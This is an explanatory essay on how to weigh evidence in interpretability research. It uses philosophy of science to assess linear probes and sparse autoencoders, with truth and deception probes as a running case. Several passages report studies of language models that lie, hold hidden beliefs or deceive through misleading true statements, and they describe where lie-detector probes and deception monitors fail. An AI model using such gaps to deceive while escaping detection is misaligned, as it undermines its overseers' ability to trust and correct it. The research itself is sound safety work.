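Skaer's lettered grids show how strong such a check can be. The makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A microscopist therefore knows which letter belongs in which square and can look for it with any kind of microscope. Hacking thinks that only a sceptic as radical as Descartes could doubt that the tiny grid has the structure it appears to have.

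The researcher's calculation assumed a hit rate and a false positive rate, which she can measure by calibrating her method. Testing it on many cases where she knows the feature is present gives the hit rate, and testing it where she knows the feature is absent gives the false positive rate. Both rates carry over to the unknown case only if it resembles the known ones. A microscope that shows a metal grid accurately can still mislead about a cell, since most of the dyes that make cells visible also poison them and may create the structures that the microscopist sees. Similarly, rates measured on AI models that researchers build with known internals may not carry over to other models.

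Calibration can also destroy independence. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) cites William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones. If the researcher adjusts her new method until it reproduces what the old one found, their later agreement is at least partly a result of that adjustment, and her probability should be closer to 0.43 than to 0.69. She can avoid this by calibrating each method on cases she constructed, without using the other method's output.

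Sylvia Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, gives a more general answer to Collins, whose regress she calls a data-technique circle. She accepts that every interpretation of raw data depends on theory, but she thinks that using several techniques that depend on different theories can remove the dependence even on assumptions that a whole scientific community shares. Stegenga and Menon quote her requirement that the techniques "must not all use the same theoretical presuppositions".

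William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, discussed the general idea in 1981 under the name of robustness. Stegenga defines a robust hypothesis as one supported by evidence from multiple techniques with independent background assumptions. Wimsatt also seems to have coined "pseudorobustness", for evidence that only appears to have this independence.

No two techniques have entirely different assumptions, and Stegenga and Menon argue that they don't need to for their evidence to be independent. Two microscopes can both depend on wave optics, for example, because wave optics is extremely well confirmed. Shared assumptions are a problem when they might be false. By this standard, two interpretability methods can safely share the arithmetic of neural networks, but not the disputed assumption that concepts are directions in activation space.

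### Using a theory to test itself

Scientists sometimes have no choice but to interpret an experiment using the theory they are testing. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that this can be legitimate and called the procedure bootstrapping. Van Fraassen illustrates it with the gas law

$$PV = RT$$

where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and R is a constant whose value the law leaves open. Suppose a gas has P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30 in some convenient units. Then R must be 6/30 = 0.2. This measurement cannot count against the law, because any three numbers would have given some value for R. Now suppose P = 3 and V = 1. With R = 0.2, the temperature has to be 15. If the thermometer reads 11 instead, no value of R fits both measurements and the law is in trouble.

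The experimenter uses the law to find R and then uses R to test the law. Glymour allows this because the same measurements, interpreted in the same way, could have contradicted it. A deception direction that a researcher computes from one set of texts is like R after the first measurement. The calculation was bound to produce some result, so the test begins with the next set of texts.

Glymour's condition is too permissive, however, and van Fraassen concedes that it may not exclude every trivial or circular case. Suppose someone believes that a thermometer on the wall and another on the table both measure the strength of the same ghost. The wall thermometer reads 20, so they infer that the ghost has strength 20 and correctly predict that the table thermometer will also read 20. The belief passes the test because the table thermometer could have read 25, which would have contradicted it. But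 the experiment supports only the claim that the thermometers agree, which is no reason to believe in the ghost.

Both thermometers would also agree if they were only responding to warmth, so the likelihood ratio does not favour the ghost over warmth. Bootstrapping therefore needs a rival explanation that predicts something different. Two methods that find the same direction in a model could both be measuring deception, but they could just as well both be measuring falsehood, and their agreement does not show which.

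According to Hasok Chang, thermometry escaped its circularity through epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original with the new one. People first trusted heat-sensitive instruments because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. But if someone keeps one hand in cold water and the other in hot, and then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. The instrument gives one reading, and people came to believe it over their hands.

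Interpretability researchers could do the same. They might start with human labels for deceptive texts, find a feature that mostly matches them, and reread the texts where the two disagree. Some of the labels may turn out to be wrong. But if researchers always change the label to match the feature, they are protecting the feature from contrary evidence, as Weber protected his waves. They need a check other than the match between feature and label, as Regnault had when he compared air thermometers with one another.

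### Relations that should hold and relations that should not

Psychologists have the same problem with constructs, which are attributes such as anxiety or reasoning ability that they cannot observe directly and infer from test scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in what they called a nomological network, a set of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) illustrates the proposal with reasoning ability. According to a leading theory of human abilities, people who reason well should tend to do well at continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and to have good working memory. A test of reasoning gains support, or construct validity, when its scores fit these expectations.

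Some of the most useful expectations are that two things will be unrelated. Lin (2027) opens *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, with an example. Researchers gave GPT models moral dilemmas and reported preferences much like people's, such as saving more lives. Others later changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. A moral preference should not depend on the options' labels. Lin also cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A study that looked only for expected similarities to human answers could have missed both problems.

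A network for the deception feature would include predictions of both kinds. The feature should be active when the model misleads someone by leaving out a fact, even if every sentence it writes is true, and it should work in languages the researchers did not use to find it. It should be inactive on honest mistakes, and its activity should not depend on which model wrote the text. A feature for falsehood would be active on honest mistakes, and a feature for GPT-4's style would not activate reliably on lies written by another author. Testing these predictions therefore provides evidence about content, which agreement between methods on a single set of texts usually cannot provide.

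A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Freiesleben would start from human psychology when building networks for language models, but accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a model than in a person. The same could be true of deception, so a failed prediction might mean that either the feature or the network is wrong.

A well-confirmed network is only part of the case that a feature is one of the model's own working parts. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for measuring language models' abilities and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, partly because it does not require the construct to exist inside the model. That may suit someone designing a reasoning test, but anyone who calls a feature a working part of the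 model has already said that it exists, so their evidence also has to meet Borsboom's causal condition.

### Errors that several methods share

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and one biologist claimed to have seen it in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes and tried to work out what they did. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artifacts. Stegenga and Menon blame a shared technique for preparing the samples, which caused an error that switching microscopes could not reveal.

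A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. For example, they analysed the substance's chemical composition and tested which enzymes destroyed its effect. Critics pointed out that all six kinds of evidence depended on the same method of purifying the substance, and that chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein. The conclusion was correct, but the critics were right that the six results were weaker evidence than six independent ones would have been.

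Even a small risk of shared error matters when there are many methods. Suppose the researcher uses five methods with the usual error rates, and all five give positive results. If the methods are independent, the likelihood ratio is 3⁵ = 243 and her probability rises from 0.2 to 0.98. But suppose there is a 5% chance that some common fault, such as a quirk in the texts, makes all five results positive whatever the truth. The ratio then falls to about 12 and the probability to about 0.74. Finding out whether the fault is present would help her more than adding a sixth method equally exposed to it.

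Even results from unrelated instruments cannot always simply be multiplied. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective who finds a blond hair and type A blood at a murder scene. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla. Of these, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the other suspects. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both characteristics, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This is true even if the laboratory tests for hair and blood are entirely separate. Something similar would happen in a language model if two methods each tended to respond to deception, but the texts on which both responded were mostly honest summaries of crime novels.

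### Methods that disagree

Stegenga's main complaint about robustness is that scientists seldom have it when they need it. His example is influenza, whose route of transmission was in dispute when he wrote in 2009. Clinicians mostly believed that it spreads by contact, because outbreaks almost never scatter over long distances and hospital staff rarely catch it without caring closely for a patient. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air, citing a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger had infected many others, as well as mathematical models of sneezes. Stegenga argues that having several kinds of evidence is "worse than useless" in such a case, because the variety created the problem.

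Stegenga's objection is too strong if the error rates are known. Suppose one of the researcher's two independent methods is positive and the other negative. The likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/7, their product is 3/7, and the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.10. She can therefore combine the results even though they conflict. The objection applies fully when nobody knows the error rates, or when the results are so different in kind that comparing them takes further assumptions. Both situations are common in interpretability, which is a reason to calibrate methods before counting how many agree.

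*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies to Stegenga that robustness also matters as an aim of inquiry. If so, a disagreement between methods gives researchers a reason to find out which one failed and why. Franklin recommends gathering more data with independent techniques. This is sound advice as long as researchers don't stop at the first agreement and discard the earlier results, which would be another case of trying ten times and reporting only the success.

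### Three questions for an interpretability result

For each of the four claims, a reader has to ask whether the result would have been different if the entity were absent, and the answer should include a number where possible. If two methods agree on a deception feature, the reader also needs to know how often they agree when the labels are shuffled.

The next question is whether the result rests on the same assumptions as the earlier evidence. Methods with different names can still share assumptions, since a probe and an SAE can use the same texts and both look for directions. A reader can check by listing what the methods share and considering, for each item, whether a mistake there would have produced both results. Anything as well established as wave optics can be left off the list.

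Finally, it matters whether the researchers fixed their prediction beforehand. If they choose a label to suit the texts that activate a feature most, the label is bound to fit those texts. To test the label, they have to say in advance which new texts should activate the feature, which should not, and what result would make them give the label up. Skaer made his prediction before he saw the pictures, and the pictures showed that he was wrong.

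## Probes: finding a concept the researcher has already named

Researchers choose a concept before they train a probe to find it, so they cannot pick a label afterwards to fit the result. The probe can also fail, so its success is some evidence that the model represents the concept. But the concept comes from the researchers, and when a probe succeeds, they still have to find out how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the probe or the texts they chose.

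### How researchers train a probe

Researchers first choose a concept, such as truth, and collect inputs that they can label with it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each statement through a language model and recorded the activation at the final full stop, since only the last position can draw on the whole statement. The next step is to fit a classifier to the activations and labels. A common choice is

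$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where **h** is the activation, **w** is a direction in activation space, b is a number that shifts the cut-off, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. A computer adjusts **w** and b until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible, and the model itself stays the same. In the earlier two-neuron example, two activations scored 11 and 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the fitting gives that direction and b = −9, then p is σ(2), or about 0.88, for the first and σ(−7), or about 0.001, for the second.

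Finally, the researchers test the probe on statements they held out of training. Poulis and colleagues fitted their probes on 1,116 of the city statements and tested them on the other 478. This test is necessary because activations in their main model have 4,096 dimensions. With fewer training statements than dimensions, some direction almost always perfectly separates the statements labelled true from those labelled false, even if the labels are random. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

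This procedure has no step for discovering which concepts the model has. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gathered 113 labelled datasets for probing, including one on whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page and another on whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. If a probe could pick out front-page headlines, few people would conclude that the model has an internal part for front pages. The probe might be combining the headline's topic with the fame of the people in it. Researchers more readily draw such a conclusion about truth or deception, though the procedure and the strength of the evidence are the same.

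### How much of the work the probe does

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does, though they may contain nearly as much. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, a researcher could use a second language model as the probe. Its success would show only that the first model's activations had preserved the information in the text.

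To measure how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a control task with arbitrary answers. They were probing the language model ELMo for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the probe had to give that tag wherever the word occurred. Every "dog" might count as a preposition, for example. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

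| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorised arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech at all. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a similar probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

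Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second than on the first (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume the activations hold no information about the random answers. Those answers depend only on which word is present, and activations usually carry that information. The paper's probing method reached 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, it would have been the worst method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. High control accuracy can therefore mean either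 that the probe is powerful or that the words are easy to read from the activations.

A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was built for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. The paper's control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they must have read something besides position. A researcher probing for deception would need a similar control for every way her deceptive texts differ from her honest ones, and she can build controls only for differences she has noticed.

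### The same probe on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. It had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. They then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal coordinates correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than guessing. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that the individual correlations would not survive the correction. They worry more about cases where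 a probe beats guessing by a wide margin but does not beat the same probe on a random network.

They propose a test for such cases. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks. If the trained network beats all of them, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A finding therefore passes the usual 5% threshold only if no random network matches it.

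They applied the test to three kinds of earlier findings. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, and their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag.

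The third finding came from Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2024 probed language models for the latitude and longitude of named places, looking for signs of a model of the world. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word in a model, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone predicted location to some extent. By its final layers, the trained network beat the randomised ones by about 25 standard deviations, so part of the finding survived. It is hard to tell how large that part is, because Méloux and colleagues report that the probe explained 0.12 of the variation from the embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers, but describe this increase as a decrease.

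For a probe, a random network is the equivalent of Chadwick's blocked particles. Untrained copies of BERT also let a probe beat guessing on sentiment, so that result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment. The location result is better evidence of learning, because the randomised networks did clearly worse. (Researchers have found that SAEs, too, produce plausible features from random networks.)

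Random networks do this well because random layers scramble a text without erasing it. Reviews that share many words still get similar activations, so a probe can learn that a review is usually negative if its activations resemble those of reviews containing "awful". *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives this explanation for its control results. Its search for features scored between 0.60 and 0.68 in three untrained models, above the 0.5 expected by chance, and between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained models.

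Testing probes on an untrained network can also expose a shortcut that shuffled labels miss. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on tasks that required comparing two numbers scored between 0.86 and 0.89 before the model had any training. No pair of numbers appeared in both the probes' training and test data, but individual numbers did, so a probe could learn a value for each number and compare them itself. Probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on these tasks, which would normally suggest that the probes weren't solving the tasks themselves.

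*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) builds the control into its terminology. A property is "decodable" if a probe can extract it, but "emergent" only if the trained network beats an untrained one. The paper measures emergence as

$$\frac{F_{\text{probe}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

where the three scores come from a probe on the trained network, the same task on a random network, and a network retrained entirely for the task. If they were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the result would be 0.5, meaning that the original training had achieved half of what was possible beyond the random network.

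A model can fail this control even if it has learned about the concept. BERT may have learned a good deal about sentiment, but a probe can already predict a review's sentiment from its words. Passing the control shows that training made the property easier to predict, which could be a side effect of learning something else. For instance, learning which place names tend to occur together would make location easier to predict, whether or not the model represented space.

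### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth has been the hardest test of probing. If researchers could read from a model's activations whether it treats its own statement as false, they would have something close to a lie detector. Azaria and Mitchell claimed in a 2023 paper that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". They trained each probe on several topics, such as animals and companies, and were careful to test it on a topic left out of its training.

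Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. The researchers then negated statements from that set, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%. These figures may overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers kept the best of ten probes each time. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that accompanies truth in the training statements. Testing on a new topic had not revealed this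 because almost all the statements on every topic were affirmative.

A probe that found nothing relevant in negated statements would have scored about 50%. These probes scored lower because they tended to get negated statements backwards, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that uses two directions. Along the general truth direction, $\mathbf{t}_G$, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain a "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, $\mathbf{t}_P$, true statements score higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. In simplified form, the activation, measured from the average, is

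$$\mathbf{a} = \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau q\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements never sees the two directions apart, so it settles on their sum. A negated statement then scores

$$\tau(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P) \cdot (\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P) = \tau\left(|\mathbf{t}_G|^2 - |\mathbf{t}_P|^2\right)$$

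If the polarity-sensitive direction is longer, the bracket is negative and true negated statements score below false ones. If the two directions are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found both the reversal and a recovery. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on statements of that kind but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The polarity-sensitive direction was dominant in these layers. At layer 7, it accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant, and probes trained the same way also worked on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two directions were about equally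 strong, so Poulis and colleagues think that analysis examined a layer where the model had only partly separated truth from polarity.

This answers much of the original objection, since the middle-layer probes passed a test they could have failed. More strikingly, in the same study, a layer-25 probe trained only on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. It could not have learned to do this from associations between cities and countries.

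Other results count against a single direction for truth. One set of statements required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on five cities reached 0.82. The activations therefore carried the information, but along a direction that the two-city probe did not read. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple city fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the old one. Poulis and colleagues read only the final position and studied models of up to about 9 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

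*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions and found that negation and a change of source still caused failures, while a change in language style left the truth direction largely intact. Overall, the evidence supports truth directions that work across a fair range of simple statements at suitable layers, but not one that works everywhere.

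### Truth, likelihood and belief

Even a probe that classified every statement correctly might be tracking something other than truth. Most true sentences are more predictable than false versions of them, and a language model's training consists largely of predicting text. That could explain why a probe trained on sums works on statements about cities, since "52" is a likelier ending for "37 + 15 =" than "55" is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. To separate truth from likelihood, researchers need true statements that are unlikely as text and false ones that are likely.

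Another problem is that the labels record what is true, not what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says in its role as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. The study checks this with five answers to each question and discards questions the model gets wrong. Discarding them is reasonable for testing whether a probe still detects the default answer when the model plays a character who denies it. But the default belief is always true on the remaining questions, so the test cannot distinguish a probe for belief from a probe for truth.

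*Did you lie?* (2026) tests activation probes on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the researchers verified in the models' written reasoning. The probes do much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. The paper concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. This conclusion holds under any standard for calling an internal state a belief.

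Even if truth probes worked perfectly, a deception monitor that relied on them would also miss statements that are misleading but not false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with such statements.

### What a probe leaves open about the model's own processing

A probe that succeeds on new kinds of text and does better than a probe of an untrained network supports a useful version of the information claim, that researchers can read the property from the activations and that training has made it easier to read. That can be enough for a monitor if the tests cover the kinds of text the monitor will be used on.

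The same result cannot establish the use claim, because fitting a probe to one layer does not involve the layers after it. Deleting those later layers would leave the model unable to produce a word but would not change the probe's accuracy. If a probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained one, that is at most indirect evidence of use, and it relies on the assumption that training tends to make properties readable when they help with prediction. Accuracy cannot establish the unit claim either, because rotating the coordinates and adjusting **w** to match gives exactly the same estimates, as with an autoencoder's reconstruction.

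*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) calls decodability necessary but not sufficient for a feature to have a causal role. The claim that it is necessary needs qualifying, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form and still uses. Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for the statements on which their probes failed.

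Researchers have to change the activations, for example by deleting the probed direction, to find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads. Recent comparisons show that a probe can succeed even when changing the activations has little or no effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studies Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, along an axis between its vision and language embeddings. Probes with access to the full activation scored at or near the maximum in every layer, and probes restricted to that axis did well across a wide range of early layers. Yet the effect of changing activations along the axis had by far its clearest peak at the fifth layer. In another model, BAGEL, probes succeeded only in certain layers, and changing the activations along a single axis had no effect.

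A concept can also remain easy to read from a model while its influence on the model's predictions declines during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through 19 stages in the training of two small language models. Probe selectivity usually rose and then stayed high. But for several concepts, including parts of speech, the model's prediction error was most sensitive to the probed directions early in training. That sensitivity later declined, though it stayed above the level for a control task. Probing only the finished model would not have revealed this change.

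Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They applied a truth probe like the one Bürger and colleagues developed to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used an SAE to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with that direction and again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

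Deleting features that ranked high in both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. Part of this gap was expected because the researchers had chosen the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. When they selected features by how active they were as well as by how closely they aligned with the probe, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers, so the probe was a better guide than its direction alone suggested. The experiment shows that a direction can influence the model's answers while many of the features most closely aligned with it do little. Even this conclusion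 assumes that the direction is made up of the SAE's entries. A researcher who doubts that these are the model's own parts could divide the direction differently.

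## Sparse autoencoders: finding features without naming them first

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it to produce a dictionary of directions, and only then look at what activates each one. But the assumption that features are sparse directions can shape the result as much as a researcher's choice of labels, so finding a direction that is active on deceptive text doesn't prove that the concept came from the model.

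### How an SAE builds its dictionary

Researchers run a large body of text through a language model and record the activations at one layer. They then train a separate network to copy each activation after first translating it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The first half of this network, the encoder, computes the long list:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

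Here **x** is the activation. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, so the multiplication scores the activation along thousands of directions at once. The numbers in $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shift the cut-offs, and f removes low scores, in the simplest version by replacing every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from what is left:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

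Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry in the dictionary and is also a direction. The decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by **z**.

Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, averaged over all the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second adds up the strengths of the active entries, and λ, which the researchers choose, sets how much that sum counts. Without it, a list this long could copy the activations perfectly in countless ways. (Some newer designs have no such penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.)

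The penalty can lead training to give a pair of properties its own dictionary entry if they often occur together, whether or not the network treats the pair as a unit. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, suppose the dictionary has one entry for each of the properties A, B and C. When A and B are both present, the SAE can copy the activation exactly by setting both entries to 1, at a loss of 2λ. The directions for A and B add up to a direction of length 1 midway between them, so a fourth entry pointing that way can copy the activation exactly on its own, at a loss of λ.

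### How the entries get their names

The entries in a trained dictionary have numbers but no names, and there are usually too many for people to read. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. To name an entry, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a short description, such as "sentiment terms".

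They then checked the description on 100 test passages. The entry was active on 50 of these, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which they picked at random. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini used only the description to predict which passages would activate the entry. The entry's interpretability score is the share of predictions that were correct, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

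### What the method assumes

An SAE can use only sums of directions, so it misdescribes a network that stores some quantity as a position on a curve. It approximates the curve with several straight directions, each of which will look like a feature. Accurate reconstruction of the network's activations does not rule out this error, because many short straight lines can follow a curve closely.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, and the features change with it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, report that Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of 1 million entries, two with 4 million and eleven with 34 million. The larger dictionaries may be revealing finer detail in the model, but the changing count makes it hard to say how many San Francisco features Claude itself has.

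The features an SAE finds also depend on the text used to collect the activations. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model that never saw Wikipedia during training. If researchers train an SAE on that model's activations as it processes Wikipedia articles, the dictionary will probably include an entry for Wikipedia's citation style. The entry would help the SAE reconstruct the activations, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that style.

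Finally, the labels depend on the vocabulary of whoever writes them. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar that corresponds to nothing in the text. A language model that has to label an entry for it will still produce a description. Ronge and colleagues found an entry labelled as references to climate change and its impacts that was active on more than 96% of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads.

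### A giraffe entry in a network without giraffes

These assumptions can produce a convincing feature that the network doesn't have. Imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw a shape from those numbers, no longer using the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

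Suppose researchers train an SAE on the later layers while people ask for hundreds of different animals. For simplicity, assume the fifty properties have perpendicular directions and a giraffe has the value 1 on each. If the SAE has one entry of length 1 per property, describing the giraffe takes fifty active entries, for a penalty of 50λ. A single giraffe entry of length 1, pointing in the combined direction, gives the same copy at a strength of √50, or about 7.1, so the penalty is only 7.1λ. Training will therefore tend to produce entries for giraffes and elephants if the dictionary has room, and may add one for fat giraffes if it has still more.

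The giraffe entry supports an information claim, since one can tell from the activations which animal someone asked for. The unit claim is false, because the drawing layers work with size and furriness. Steering would not easily expose the mistake, because adding the giraffe direction sets all fifty properties at once, so the network would draw a giraffe.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model differs from this network because it can do a huge number of tasks but does only a few at a time. Even the properties that matter within one task are therefore inactive on most text. The tasks must also share the dictionary's limited space. If a model had 1,000 tasks with fifty properties each, one entry per property would take 50,000 entries, which would fit in the Gemma dictionary. Entries for 1,000 particular cases of each task would take a million entries, too many for that dictionary.

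The reply is reasonable, but it works only if the dictionary is too small to hold the million cases, and a dictionary of 34 million entries would have room for them. Researchers usually build larger dictionaries hoping to find more of the model's features, but if the defenders are right about why SAEs avoid the giraffe problem, larger dictionaries could make the problem worse.

### SAEs trained on random networks

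Researchers can also use real networks to test whether SAEs find plausible features where a network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several kinds of random version. Some had every weight randomised, some kept the trained word embeddings, and some were the models before any training.

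They added a control that should fail. It kept the trained model but replaced each word's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the word occurred, so the model could not even detect a repeated word. For 100 entries from each SAE, a large language model wrote a description of each entry and then used it to judge which highlighted words had actually activated that entry.

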